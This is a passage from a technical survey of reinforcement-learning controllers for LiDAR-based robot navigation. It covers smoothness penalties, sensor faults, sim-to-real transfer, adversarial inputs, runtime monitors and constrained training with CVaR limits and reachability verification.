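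A more direct method adds a term to the actor's own training loss:

λ × average of ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖²,

where s and s′ are consecutive observations from the buffer. Ahn and colleagues prove that this also limits the difference between commands in situations that can lead to the same next situation. The average squared difference between those commands is at most twice the average in the formula. Neighbouring observations often lead to similar places, so the term should make the policy less steep as well. They increase λ gradually from zero, which lets the actor learn the task before it learns to be smooth. With PPO and SAC on five control tasks, this reduced oscillation in all ten combinations without lowering the average reward in any.

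The results with TD3 are more mixed. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) used the same term but removed any part of its update that opposed the actor's main update. On Hopper, the oscillation score fell from 3.06 to 0.24, but the reward also fell. On a simulated lunar lander, oscillation fell from 1.82 to 0.31 and the reward rose from 206 to 266. The actual reward can still drop because removing the opposing part protects only the critic's estimate during one small update. L2C2, another method in the comparison, raised TD3's oscillation score on a pendulum task from 2.31 to 3.29.

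Penalising every change in the command also discourages a steady turn into a side corridor. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) instead penalises changes in how fast the command changes, along with differences between the command and a prediction from the previous state. Sending several commands at once and executing them without new sensor readings is riskier. In *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), doing so cut TD3's reward on a walking task from 717 to 22. The paper's own method kept the reward at 786 and more than halved one of its smoothness measures.

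None of these tasks involved avoiding obstacles, which can require a sudden change of command. Averaging the last five commands, for example, delays the response by about 0.2 seconds at ten commands a second, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 10 cm during that delay. Any smoothing therefore requires repeating the collision tests, with people stepping out at short range.

### One scan, two moving people

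A single scan doesn't measure velocity, so two scenes can produce identical scans but need opposite commands. Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 m/s towards a goal straight ahead, and a person 3 metres in front of it walks towards it at 1 m/s. In one scene the person also drifts to the robot's left at 0.25 m/s, and in the other to its right at the same speed. The robot has a radius of 0.25 metres and the person 0.3, so they touch if their centres come within 0.55 metres of each other.

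| Robot's choice | Closest distance, person drifting left | Closest distance, person drifting right |
|---|---|---|
| Steer 30° left | 0 m | 0.99 m |
| Steer 30° right | 0.99 m | 0 m |
| Drive straight on | 0.49 m | 0.49 m |
| Stop | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |

The figures ignore the time needed to turn or brake. The robot has to steer right in one scene and left in the other, but a memoryless controller must choose the same command in both. Of the four choices, only stopping avoids a collision in both scenes, which is one reason controllers trained among people can become too cautious. A developer can check for the problem by replaying a failed run with the person's sideways motion reversed. If the first command stays the same, the controller isn't using the person's velocity.

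Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2021), in *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much information about obstacle velocity matters for TD3. Their simulated vehicle moved forward at a constant speed and controlled only its sideways motion. It received exact obstacle positions instead of a LiDAR scan. They trained plain TD3, TD3 with the two previous observations added, and TD3 with an LSTM, each with and without obstacle velocities. They repeated every training run ten times.

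In the simpler task, the vehicle had to pass between two obstacles that moved sideways together. Without velocity data, plain TD3 failed almost completely. Both forms of memory helped a great deal but didn't match the results with full information. The harder task had twelve obstacles, each with a rule about which side to pass on. All three versions did worse without velocity data, and neither form of memory made up for the missing data. The LSTM version performed about the same as plain TD3, which suggests that it had learned to react only to positions.

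Two positions are enough to calculate a velocity, so the information was available, but the network did not learn to use it. The calculation is harder with LiDAR because the network has to separate an obstacle's movement from the shift caused by the robot's own turning. At 1 rad/s, turning shifts a point 3 metres away by about 30 cm between scans, while a person walking at 1 m/s moves only 10 cm. This may be why extra scans made almost no difference in van Rietbergen's test with TD3.

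### Practising dangerous encounters

Knowing the velocities isn't enough if training rarely includes a difficult encounter. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, gave TD3 the obstacles' speeds and directions and varied the difficulty of its training. They measured the risk of a situation by projecting 121 constant commands forward and counting how many ended in a collision:

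risk = colliding commands / 121.

Researchers trained 21 controllers, one for each combination of seven risk distributions and three mixes of one, two and three obstacles, and tested them all on the same 2,000 situations. Success rose with the share of high-risk situations and the number of obstacles in training. A controller trained in the usual way, with long episodes and randomly placed obstacles, handled only 70–75% of the test situations. The problem was that at least 60% of random starts offered little to learn from. In a sample of 64,000, about 36% had no risk, and in another 24% all 121 commands led to a collision.

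Training only on the most dangerous situations also worked worse than training on a broad mix weighted towards high-risk ones. Models of a four-wheeled robot and a ship showed the same pattern. The comparison with random training somewhat favours the new method, because the test situations came from the same generator as its training situations. The risk measure is also crude, since a robot that changes its command halfway may escape a situation rated as hopeless.

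More recent controllers still do worse as scenes get more crowded, as plain TD3 did in the ACR-TD3 tests. Park and colleagues had much better results with up to 20 obstacles, but they used PPO and gave the network far more information. A tracking program turned LiDAR scans into a list of people's positions and velocities for the network. At each training step, a safety rule based on relative motion computed a corrected command. The robot executed the network's own command, and the reward penalised any difference from the corrected one. This version had a success rate above 95% with obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s, while a version that executed the corrected commands during training reached 72.3%.

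The tracker can also be wrong. In a test with a real humanoid robot among five pedestrians, it merged two people into one and briefly showed a nearly stationary person as approaching. The robot still reached its goal without a collision. Filters that correct commands at run time can also use the tracker's velocity estimates, but they are affected by the same errors.

### Freezing and crawling

A controller that hardly moves can still have a low collision rate. Park and colleagues' humanoid, trained with another safety rule that judges danger by whether the robot and obstacle are on course to meet, collided in only 1% of episodes, but it ran out of time in 76% and reached the goal in 23%. That version never got past the second of four training stages, so the rule may have made learning too difficult as well as making the robot too cautious.

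Freezing often results from too large a collision penalty. Crawling is harder to notice because the robot makes progress. At 0.05 m/s it covers only 2.5 metres in 50 seconds and may never reach the first obstacle. Measuring collisions per run would therefore make the controller look safe, whereas measuring collisions per kilometre would reveal the problem if the test is long enough.

Timeouts can come from several of the failures described here, and the logs usually tell them apart.

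| Failure | Distance driven | Forward speed | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop in a dead end | Long, within a small area | Normal | Repeats with each lap |
| Swinging at a wall | Almost none | Near zero | Keeps changing sign |
| Freezing | Almost none | Near zero | Near zero |
| Crawling | Short, towards the goal | Low and steady | Normal or low |

A small penalty for each step, or a larger one for running out of time, discourages the robot from standing still. It also makes the robot accept more collision risk to save time, so the developer has to measure the collision and timeout rates again. Alternatively, the developer can leave the network unchanged and add a recovery behaviour, such as backing up, that starts after several seconds without progress. Backing up requires a scanner that covers the area behind the robot, and recovery won't help if the controller freezes again as soon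 as it takes over.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A controller can also lose a good behaviour during training. Every update changes weights that the network uses in many situations, so learning to pass a pedestrian can alter how the robot drives through a doorway. The replay buffer limits this by mixing old experience with new, but its size is fixed. Hart and Okhrin used a buffer of 100,000 records in training runs of up to 20 million steps, so at the end of the longest runs it held only the last 0.5% of the experience. Once a robot stops crashing in doorways, new records eventually replace those of the crashes. If the critics then begin to overestimate the value of a tight turn through the door, nothing corrects the error until the robot starts crashing again.

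*Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) reports that TD3 can find an optimal policy but that later policies in the same run "may be arbitrarily bad". Its method replaces the old policy only when test episodes show with high probability that the new one is better, which made individual training runs more consistent. *Ctrl-Z* (2019) returns to the last checkpoint when performance drops. This improved DDPG on five of six tasks but made little difference to TD3, which was already fairly stable. These were standard control tasks, so it remains unclear how often TD3 navigation controllers deteriorate in this way.

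A developer should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and test them, instead of using the last one by default. In TD7, Fujimoto and colleagues judge a checkpoint by its worst episode out of up to 20. This rule can mislead in navigation, because the run with the lowest reward may not be the most dangerous. Under the reward of Ali and colleagues, a timeout after 500 steps would score −60, but a collision at step 50 would score only −16. The rule could then replace a controller that sometimes freezes with one that sometimes crashes. Developers can avoid this by comparing collisions and timeouts separately.

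Testing many checkpoints can also make some look safer than they are by chance. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true collision rate of 5%, and each drives 100 independent test runs. The chance that at least one of them records no more than one collision is about 85%. The developer would probably pick that checkpoint and report a collision rate of 1% or less. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to choose the checkpoint on one set of maps and measure its collision rate on a separate set.

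## Failures of sensing and of transfer to the real robot

Testing on a separate set of maps measures the collision rate in simulation, and the physical robot may collide more often. Ali's thesis on TD3 with a simulated Jackal reports that its tests added no noise to the LiDAR readings, took the robot's position directly from the simulator, and used only stationary obstacles. A physical robot has none of these advantages. Researchers call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

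*A Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Olayemi, Van and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a TD3 controller on a Husky, a four-wheeled robot, both in simulation and on the real robot. Success fell from 86% in simulation to 70% on the real robot, while collisions rose from 10% to 20% and timeouts from 4% to 10%. The paper doesn't give the number of trials. With 50 runs in each setting, the 16-point drop in success would be borderline statistically significant.

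The researchers observed that the smallest obstacle distance from the physical scanner differed from the simulated one by about 0.4 metres. They call this difference slight, but their simulator counted anything within 0.5 metres of the robot as a collision. If the real readings were 0.4 metres too long, an obstacle 0.5 metres away would appear to be 0.9 metres away.

### Six kinds of sensor fault

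*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists six sensor faults for a simulator used to study the consequences of robot failures. Its noise fault applies to joint sensors, but all six have LiDAR equivalents.

| Fault | Onset | Example for a surface 2 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gradual | Readings scatter between 1.95 and 2.05 m |
| Bias drift | Gradual | Every ray reads 0.1 m too long, and the error grows |
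| Scale error | Gradual | A 5% error gives 2.1 m here and 8.4 m for a surface at 8 m |
| Delay | Gradual | The reading shows the distance 0.2 s ago |
| Dropout | Sudden | No reading for a while |
| Dead zone | Sudden | No reading at all between 1.9 and 2.1 m |

Gradual sensor faults are easy to miss because the robot drives normally at first. Parking it at a measured distance from a flat wall each morning would reveal drift and scale errors before they use up the safety margin.

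### Small errors on every ray, large errors on a few

Ordinary noise shifts every reading slightly, whereas a reflection can make one of 21 readings wrong by several metres and leave the rest exact. A controller that tolerates ordinary noise may therefore fail badly on reflections.

Suppose a network's turning rate changes by at most 0.5 rad/s for each metre of error in its worst reading. If all 21 readings are off by up to 5 cm, the command changes by at most 0.025 rad/s, which hardly matters. If one reading is 10 metres instead of 1.5, the command could change by up to 4.25 rad/s. That is more than the full range of 2 rad/s from hard right to hard left, so the limit no longer constrains the command.

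Training with noise has the same weakness. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm will practically never produce an error of 8.5 metres, so the network is never trained on one.

Keeping only the shortest distance in each group of rays, as Cimurs and colleagues do, changes the effect of both kinds of error. With ten rays per group and noise of 3 cm, the shortest reading is on average about 4.6 cm too short. A gap between two boxes then looks about 9 cm narrower, which is enough to make some of the tightest passages on a BARN course appear closed. A single ray that falsely reads long does no harm, because the other nine still detect the obstacle, but one that falsely reads short, perhaps because of dust, makes the whole group appear blocked. Grouping doesn't help with a glass door, where every ray in the group can be wrong in the same direction.

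### Glass, mirrors and obstacles outside the scanning plane

Clear glass lets most of the laser light through, so the scanner measures the distance to whatever is behind the glass or gets no return. A mirror reflects the ray to another object, and the scanner records the length of the whole path as if it were straight. Researchers had verified controllers for a small racing car in a mathematical model, but the car still crashed because of reflected rays.

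The software has to replace a missing return with a number, and no choice is always safe. Using the maximum range makes a glass wall look like open space, while using zero makes an empty hall larger than the scanner's range look like an obstacle touching the robot. Olayemi and colleagues replace infinite readings with zero when they convert scans into a virtual scene. A developer should at least use the same rule in simulation and on the robot, and preferably give the network a separate input that marks missing readings.

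A scanner's single horizontal plane also misses low kerbs. Adding a sensor that can detect them does not fully solve the problem. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a robot with a camera made ten real-world trials and succeeded in 60% indoors and 40% outdoors. The paper attributes most failures to obstacles unlike those in training, such as a small square kerb.

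More sensor data can make navigation worse. *Safe-VLN* (2023) compared LiDAR scanners in simulation for a robot that follows instructions in everyday language. The robot avoided collisions better with a 3D LiDAR mounted at 1.5 metres than with a 2D one. Mounting the 3D LiDAR at 1.0 metres, or combining the 2D and 3D scans, gave more information about obstacles but lowered navigation performance. The researchers suspect errors in the reconstructed 3D readings.

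### Acting on an old scan

Suppose a robot drives at 1.2 m/s, and 0.2 seconds pass between a scan and the wheels' response. The robot moves 0.24 metres in that time. If the scan showed an obstacle 0.6 metres away, only 0.36 metres remain when braking begins. At a braking rate of 2 m/s², the robot needs 1.2²/(2 × 2) = 0.36 metres to stop, so it stops just as it touches the obstacle. If the controller was trained in a simulation without delay, the same braking there would have left 0.24 metres to spare.

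Delay also makes steering less stable. In the earlier example of a controller that turns at ω = Kθ ten times a second, the swings grew only if K was above 20. With a delay of two steps, the angle follows

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − KΔt θₖ₋₂,

and the limit falls to about 6.2. A controller with K = 10 would settle smoothly in a simulator without delay but swing from side to side on the robot.

Part of the delay comes from sensors that run more slowly than the controller. The four-legged robot in *TAME-Nav* (2026) receives 50 commands a second but only ten LiDAR scans, so about five commands rely on each scan. The last of them uses data at least 0.08 seconds old. The camera robot with the kerb problem ran its network on a separate laptop, which added transmission time.

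A developer can measure the delay, reproduce it in training, and add the last few commands to the observation. The network can then account for commands that have been sent but not yet carried out. It still can't react to anything that appeared after the scan, so it has to drive more slowly or keep a larger distance from obstacles.

### When the motion doesn't match the command

The Jackal and the Husky turn by dragging their wheels sideways, and the amount of slip depends on the floor. If slip reduces a 90° turn to 72°, the robot ends up pointing 18° off course and would be 62 cm to one side of its intended path after driving 2 metres. The controller can correct part of this error because the next scan shows where the walls are. But if the software estimates the robot's position from wheel rotations, slip also introduces an error in the goal's position that the controller can't correct.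 The goal's direction is then wrong, and the robot may avoid obstacles but drive to the wrong place.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, tested how much of the gap comes from such mismatches. They trained controllers with SAC and used this procedure:

1. Drive the target robot and record its commands, positions and velocity readings.
2. Fit a small network that predicts the robot's movement over the next tenth of a second from its current velocity reading and recent commands.
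3. Fit a second model that predicts what the robot's velocity sensor will report.
4. Train the controller in a simulator that uses both models, and give it its last few velocity readings as extra inputs.

On a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, this controller reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials. A controller trained with the simulator's standard motion model did so in only 4 of 20 trials and collided in the other 16. This is strong evidence that errors in the simulated motion alone can make a controller fail, although these errors differ between legged and wheeled robots.

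The Jackal was tested only in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator. Without a global planner, collisions fell from 26.9% to 9.3% on 100 BARN courses, and success rose from 71.2% to 81.3%. Timeouts rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, so part of the drop in collisions came from runs timing out instead.

When Qian and colleagues calculated the velocity input from the predicted movement instead of imitating the velocity sensor, the success rate fell from 81.7% to 53.0%. The training data has to reproduce the sensor's lags and errors because the controller will encounter them on the robot.

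### A different body or scanner position

A network learns distances that suit the body it trained with. A wider robot gets the same scan in the same place, but its corners are closer to the wall. Wang and colleagues measured this in simulation with imitation learning. They used demonstrations from a robot 0.42 metres long and 0.33 metres wide, then tested five larger bodies that also had a higher top speed.

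| Length × width | Demonstrations unchanged | Scaled at run time | Retrained for the new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 0.6 m | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| 1.2 × 0.6 m | 61% | 87% | 95% |
| 1.4 × 0.6 m | 61% | 70% | 100% |
| 1.2 × 0.9 m | 29% | 53% | 95% |
| 1.4 × 0.9 m | 30% | 44% | 94% |

Scaling at run time adapts a trained network to a robot of a different size. For a robot twice as large as the one used in training, the program halves every distance before passing it to the network and doubles the speed the network outputs. A single factor applies to the whole body, so the program treats a long, narrow robot as if it were wide too and keeps it out of gaps it could fit through.

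Another approach is to give the network the body's dimensions as inputs. DRL-DCLP does this, and with these five bodies it collided in at most 0.2% of simulated runs on average. That result did not carry over when Wang and colleagues ran DRL-DCLP on a real TurtleBot2 with four body shapes, most of them extending further on one side or end than on the other. It completed none of 40 trials, colliding in 31 and timing out in nine. The retrained controllers completed all 40 on the same layouts. The test doesn't show whether the lopsided shapes, the real sensor or the layouts caused DRL-DCLP's failures.

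If someone remounts the scanner 5° off, an obstacle 3 metres away appears 26 cm to the side. Cargo can also block its view. *RangeNav* (2026) describes a robot whose rear payload box hid part of the scan, so the software masked the rear 120°. This removes false obstacles, but the robot can no longer detect real ones in that third of its surroundings.

### How wide a view does the Husky need?

Olayemi, Van and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of LiDAR Configuration on Goal-Based Navigation*, trained three TD3 controllers at Queen's University Belfast with different fields of view. They calculated the middle one from the scanner's width, h = 103 mm, and a minimum obstacle distance, L = 100 mm:

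field of view = 2 arctan(h/2L) ≈ 54.5°.

The other two were 10° narrower and 10° wider. Each controller drove 100 runs in each of four simulated layouts. All three succeeded in more than 85% of runs in the easiest layout. In the harder layouts, the success rate of the narrowest fell as low as 12%, while the other two reached 95%.

The researchers conclude that the calculated angle is enough for fixed obstacles, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. The three controllers had 10, 20 and 30 rays, and the one with the narrowest view also had the fewest rays. The formula is also doubtful, because it uses the scanner's width and ignores the robot's. At 0.3 metres, the distance that counted as a collision, a 54.5° view is only 31 cm across. That is much narrower than a Husky, so a box in front of one corner can be out of view.

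The paper shows six physical runs, one for each of the three controllers in each of two layouts. All three reached the goal with one obstacle, but the controller with the narrowest field of view collided when there were two. Five successes in six runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The paper also describes the real scanner as having 16 rays spread over 360°. If that description is literal, only two or three rays would fall within the 54.5° that the middle controller had covered with 20, and the paper doesn't explain how the other inputs were filled.

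The TD3 controller that Xu and colleagues trained on 250 courses completed all nine of its real runs on the Jackal. *ADEPT* (2025) reports a longer test but doesn't identify its controller as TD3. Its Jackal drove three outdoor trials of about 1.3 km each without tuning on the real robot. Even if there were no failures in those 3.9 km, the true failure rate could be as high as one every 1.3 km.

### Deliberate changes to the input

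Deliberate changes to a controller's inputs, or an unlucky combination of small errors, can do more damage than random noise of the same size. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a collision-avoidance network trained with Deep Q-Network. Both noise and deliberate changes to the network's inputs sharply increased collisions, and larger changes caused more of them.

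Testing can miss the inputs where a network is vulnerable. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 25 networks with PPO for a simple grid game in which an agent must avoid obstacles. No network collided in its 500 test episodes, which totalled about 120,000 steps. A systematic search still found that, in 0.05–0.09% of the possible input range, a small shift in the position reading made the agent move into an obstacle that its sensors had reported. When the agents started near those inputs, they collided about 1–2% of the time.

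If the test steps had covered the range evenly, each network would have received dozens of such inputs. But a trained agent normally visits only a small part of the range, and a sensor fault can push its inputs outside that part. Corsi and colleagues also studied LiDAR navigation networks trained with PPO and TD3, and they think neural networks in general probably share the weakness.

The 2020 paper's defence assumes that the true observation lies within a distance ε of the measured one. For each possible action, it calculates the lowest value the network could assign within that range, then picks the action for which this value is highest. This prevented many of the collisions. But ε has to stay small, because setting it to 8 metres to allow for glass would make the defence treat every open direction as a possible wall. Moving would then have no advantage over staying still.

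### Noise injection

The simplest remedy is to add sensor errors during training, but this can make the controller perform worse. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained TD3 with 20 LiDAR readings in a simulated 10 by 10 metre arena. They then added zones where each reading had a random error of up to 5 metres. Success fell from 87.2% without a zone to 51.4% with a 7 by 7 metre zone. Training with smaller noise zones made TD3 worse in every test, including the one without noise, where success fell to 69.6%.

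The same training with noise made PPO succeed more often, but also crash more often. In 100 runs with the large zone, the PPO controller trained without noise succeeded 26 times, crashed 24 times and timed out 50 times. The one trained with noise had learned to keep driving when its readings were useless, and it succeeded 49 times, crashed 51 times and never timed out.

This happened because the reward penalized waiting in the noise as much as crashing. The penalty was 1 point for a collision and 50 × 1/50 = 1 point for a full episode of 50 steps. A developer who wants the robot to stop when it can't see has to make the penalty for stopping smaller than the penalty for a collision. The injected errors should also match the real scanner's, with small noise on all rays and occasional missing or false returns on a few.

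### Randomised simulation

Domain randomisation gives each simulated episode new values for friction, delay, sensor noise and scanner position, in the hope that the real robot's values fall within the range. *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* (2026) combines random LiDAR errors with two measured features of the real system, replaying the scanner's actual ray pattern and modelling the parts of the robot's body that block the rays.

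Its test procedure would also suit wheeled robots. For each method, the researchers find the hardest course with at least 80% success in simulation, then run 20 trials at the same difficulty on the real robot. Any drop in the success rate directly measures the gap between simulation and the real robot.

Randomising over a wide range reduces performance. If training delays vary from 0 to 0.3 seconds and the network can't infer the current delay, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s has to allow 36 cm for the worst case. A real robot with a delay of 0.05 seconds needs only 6 cm, so it keeps 30 cm more distance than necessary and may fail to enter a doorway it could pass through. Giving the network its recent commands and velocities can help it estimate the actual delay.

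### Digital twins and fine-tuning

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a robot and its surroundings, updated with live sensor data. In Olayemi and colleagues' 2024 system, a program groups the Husky's LiDAR points into clusters and places a box in the simulator for each cluster. The network drives the virtual robot, and the real robot follows the same commands. If the virtual robot comes too close to an obstacle, the real robot stops while TD3 retrains the network in the twin. Once training finds a way through, both robots continue.

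The paper reports 98% success and 2% collisions with the digital twin, compared with 70% success and 20% collisions without it. Much of this improvement may come from stopping near obstacles rather than from retraining, since the experiment did not test stopping alone. Stopping also makes journeys longer, and people may have moved by the time training ends. The twin lacks anything the scanner cannot detect, such as a glass door. Each retraining changes the network, so the collision rate measured before it no longer applies.

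Fine-tuning on the real robot avoids the simulator's errors but risks real crashes. Another 1,000 training runs of 20 seconds would take more than five hours of driving, and at the Husky's collision rate, about one run in five would end in a crash until the controller improved. Low speeds, soft obstacles and a person with a stop button reduce the damage but also make training less like normal operation. It is usually safer to use real driving to correct the simulator, as Qian and colleagues did. They used about 44 minutes of driving as training data for the Go2, then trained the controller in five minutes.

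### Detecting unfamiliar observations

A monitor can slow or stop the robot when the network's inputs look unlike the training data, without changing the network itself. One common design trains a second network to compress and reconstruct each scan. This second network reconstructs scans like those in training with little error, so a large error suggests that a scan is unfamiliar. If the developer keeps TD3's two critics after training, a wide gap between their estimates can also serve as a warning, though the estimates can be close and still be wrong.

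The main drawback of a scan monitor is unnecessary stops. At ten scans a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one scan in 1,000 stops the robot about every 100 seconds. Waiting for three warnings in a row removes many false alarms but delays a real one by 0.2 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels another 24 cm.

A monitor of this kind can detect a failing scanner, a blocked sector or a burst of noise, because the resulting scans are unusual. But it can miss a closed glass door, which can produce the same scan as an open doorway, and the network has processed thousands of those. To detect the glass, the robot needs a different kind of sensor, such as sonar or a contact bumper.

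## Training under a limit on collision risk

A monitor can stop the robot, but it doesn't improve the network's driving. Raising the collision penalty can make the network collide less often, but as the shortcut example showed, a policy that risks collisions can still earn more reward overall. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer state the acceptable risk directly.

### A limit instead of a price

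The training program gives each step two separate numbers, a reward and a cost c. If J_R is the average total reward per episode and J_C the average total cost, the task is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ b.

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed it as the standard way to state safety problems in reinforcement learning. If a collision has a cost of 1, ends the episode, and is the only event with a cost, then J_C is the collision rate, and b = 0.02 allows two collisions per 100 episodes. The cost can also count near misses, such as steps spent within half a metre of an obstacle.

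The usual solution is a penalty that adjusts itself. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train the controller on the reward r − λc. Their method, RCPO, updates the penalty λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, as training goes on:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(J_C − b) ),

where η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.02, η is 100, and 12% of recent episodes ended in a collision. Then λ rises by 10, and each collision costs 10 points more from then on. Once the collision rate drops below 2%, λ falls again. In TD3, the replay buffer should store r and c separately, so that the program can apply the current λ to old records.

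RCPO keeps behavior closer to a set limit than a fixed penalty does. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with PPO and set a limit on average motor torque of 25% of the maximum. With the penalty weight λ fixed at 0.1, average torque ranged from 13.6% to 32.8% across the six robots. With RCPO, it ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three robots slightly exceeded the limit.

Tessler and colleagues also prove that RCPO settles on a controller that meets the limit. The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time, whereas training programs often keep them fixed. It also assumes that some small change would make any controller that breaks the limit safer, and nobody can check this for a neural network with LiDAR input.

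The multiplier λ also reacts late, because it keeps rising while the collision rate is above the limit, even if the rate is already falling. It therefore peaks just as the rate reaches the limit, so it keeps pushing the controller towards excessive caution. It then falls until the collision rate exceeds the limit again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reduces these swings by adding one term to λ for the current excess over the limit and another for how fast that excess is changing.

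*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to give each state its own multiplier, so a doorway can carry a higher penalty than open floor. But these multipliers swing more than a single multiplier does, and the network can lose the penalty for a place that is still dangerous. The method adds a quadratic penalty on violations to steady the multipliers. With any of these methods, a robot running a checkpoint saved at the wrong point in the cycle may exceed the collision limit or hardly move.

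In Xu and colleagues' BARN tests, TD3 with a collision constraint succeeded more often than plain TD3.

### What an average hides

A limit on average cost can accept a controller that occasionally does very badly. Compare two controllers over 100 episodes each:

| Costs of the 100 episodes | Average | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 90 episodes cost 0, ten cost 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Every episode costs 3 | 3 | 3 |

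If the cost counts steps spent close to an obstacle, the first controller keeps well clear in nine drives out of ten and spends 20 steps close to a wall in the tenth, an average of 2 steps per drive. It meets a limit of 2.5 on the average, while the second controller exceeds it. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection to limits on average cost.

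The last column is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, for the worst 10% of episodes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use this definition for an episode cost C:

CVaR_α = minimum over u of [ u + average of max(C − u, 0) / (1 − α) ].

Here α = 0.9 refers to the worst tenth, which some papers write as α = 0.1. If u = 10 for the first controller, ten episodes exceed u by 10 each, so the average excess over all 100 episodes is 1. Dividing by 0.1 gives 10, and adding u gives 20. Any u from 0 to 20 gives the same result, and any other u gives a larger one.

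The value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest cost such that at least 90% of episodes are at or below it. The first controller's VaR is 0, so VaR alone would not reflect any of the ten bad episodes.

CVaR adds little to a direct limit on the collision rate if the only cost is 1 for a collision. For a collision rate p of up to 10%, CVaR at α = 0.9 equals p/0.1, so limiting it to 0.2 limits the collision rate to 2%. Chow and colleagues note that a direct limit on probability suits tasks with a clear failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. CVaR is more useful when failures differ in severity, such as brushing a box and hitting a person at full speed.

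*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) sets a cost limit of 25 per episode in its standard tests but only 0.1 where it aims for almost no collisions. Saying that a controller "satisfies its safety constraint" therefore means little without giving the limit and defining the cost.

### VIA: TD3 with a CVaR limit

In May 2026, He, Huang and colleagues at the University of Liverpool published a method called VIA in the paper *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. VIA adds a CVaR limit to TD3 and then calculates how the trained network responds to small sensor errors.

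The simulated TurtleBot3 trained in a 10 by 10 metre arena with eight cylinders, four of them in random positions. The network receives 20 LiDAR distances, the distance and direction of the goal, and the previous command. Coming within 0.4 metres of an obstacle counts as a collision and ends the episode. The risk limit applies to the number of steps per episode with an obstacle closer than 0.5 metres. The CVaR of this number is limited to 10, so the worst tenth of episodes may average up to ten such steps.

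This cost is a poor measure of collisions. At 0.5 m/s and ten commands a second, a robot crosses the 10 cm between the two thresholds in two steps, so a head-on crash adds only about 3 to the cost. Passing a pillar slowly at 0.45 metres for 12 steps adds 12. A controller that crashed head-on in every episode would have a CVaR of about 3, well within the limit, so the reward has to deter such crashes.

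VIA adds three things to TD3.

1. The network gets an extra input, a cost budget e. It starts at u, an estimate of the cost that only a tenth of episodes reach, and changes after each step to (e − c)/γ. With u = 3 and γ = 0.99, a step close to an obstacle leaves 2.02 and a clear step leaves 3.03. The budget indicates how near the episode is to joining the worst tenth.
2. A cost critic predicts a spread of possible future costs instead of a single average, and VIA averages only the predictions at or above the budget. If the critic predicts 0, 1, 2, 6 and 12 and the budget is 5, the result is 9, whereas the plain average is 4.2. The actor then favours commands with a high reward estimate minus λ times this figure.
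3. After every 70 episodes, the program corrects u. If more than a tenth of the episodes cost at least u, it raises u, and if fewer do, it lowers u. This uses the costs of actual episodes, because the critic learns partly from old records and may misjudge the current controller.

The multiplier λ rises when u plus the average episode cost exceeds 10, but that sum is not the CVaR. For the controller with 90 episodes of cost 0 and ten of cost 20, u can settle just above 0. The sum is then about 2, so λ falls even though the CVaR is 20. For a controller whose episodes all cost 6, the sum is 12, so λ rises even though the CVaR is 6. The paper reports the trained controllers' average costs but not their CVaR, so a reader cannot tell whether the controllers met the limit.

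### How POLAR bounds the commands

After training, He and colleagues calculate how much the network's command could change if each input were wrong by up to 0.01 (1 cm for distances in metres). The commands the network could issue under such errors form its reachable action set. Testing random errors could miss the most extreme commands, so the researchers use POLAR, a method that Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) developed for neural-network controllers.

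The simplest way to bound a network's output is to track the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, but this does not account for neurons sharing inputs. Suppose two neurons both pass on a distance x between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such overestimates grow from layer to layer.

POLAR avoids much of this by describing each neuron with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the original input errors plus an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's approximation error. The calculation has five steps.

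1. Write each input as its measured value plus 0.01z, where z can be anything from −1 to 1.
2. Combine the polynomials using the layer's weights. In the example, x − x cancels to exactly 0.
3. Replace the activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its sum, with a polynomial, and widen the interval to cover the largest error.
4. Drop the highest-order terms, add their largest possible size to the interval, and repeat for the next layer.
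5. Read off the lowest and highest possible v and ω.

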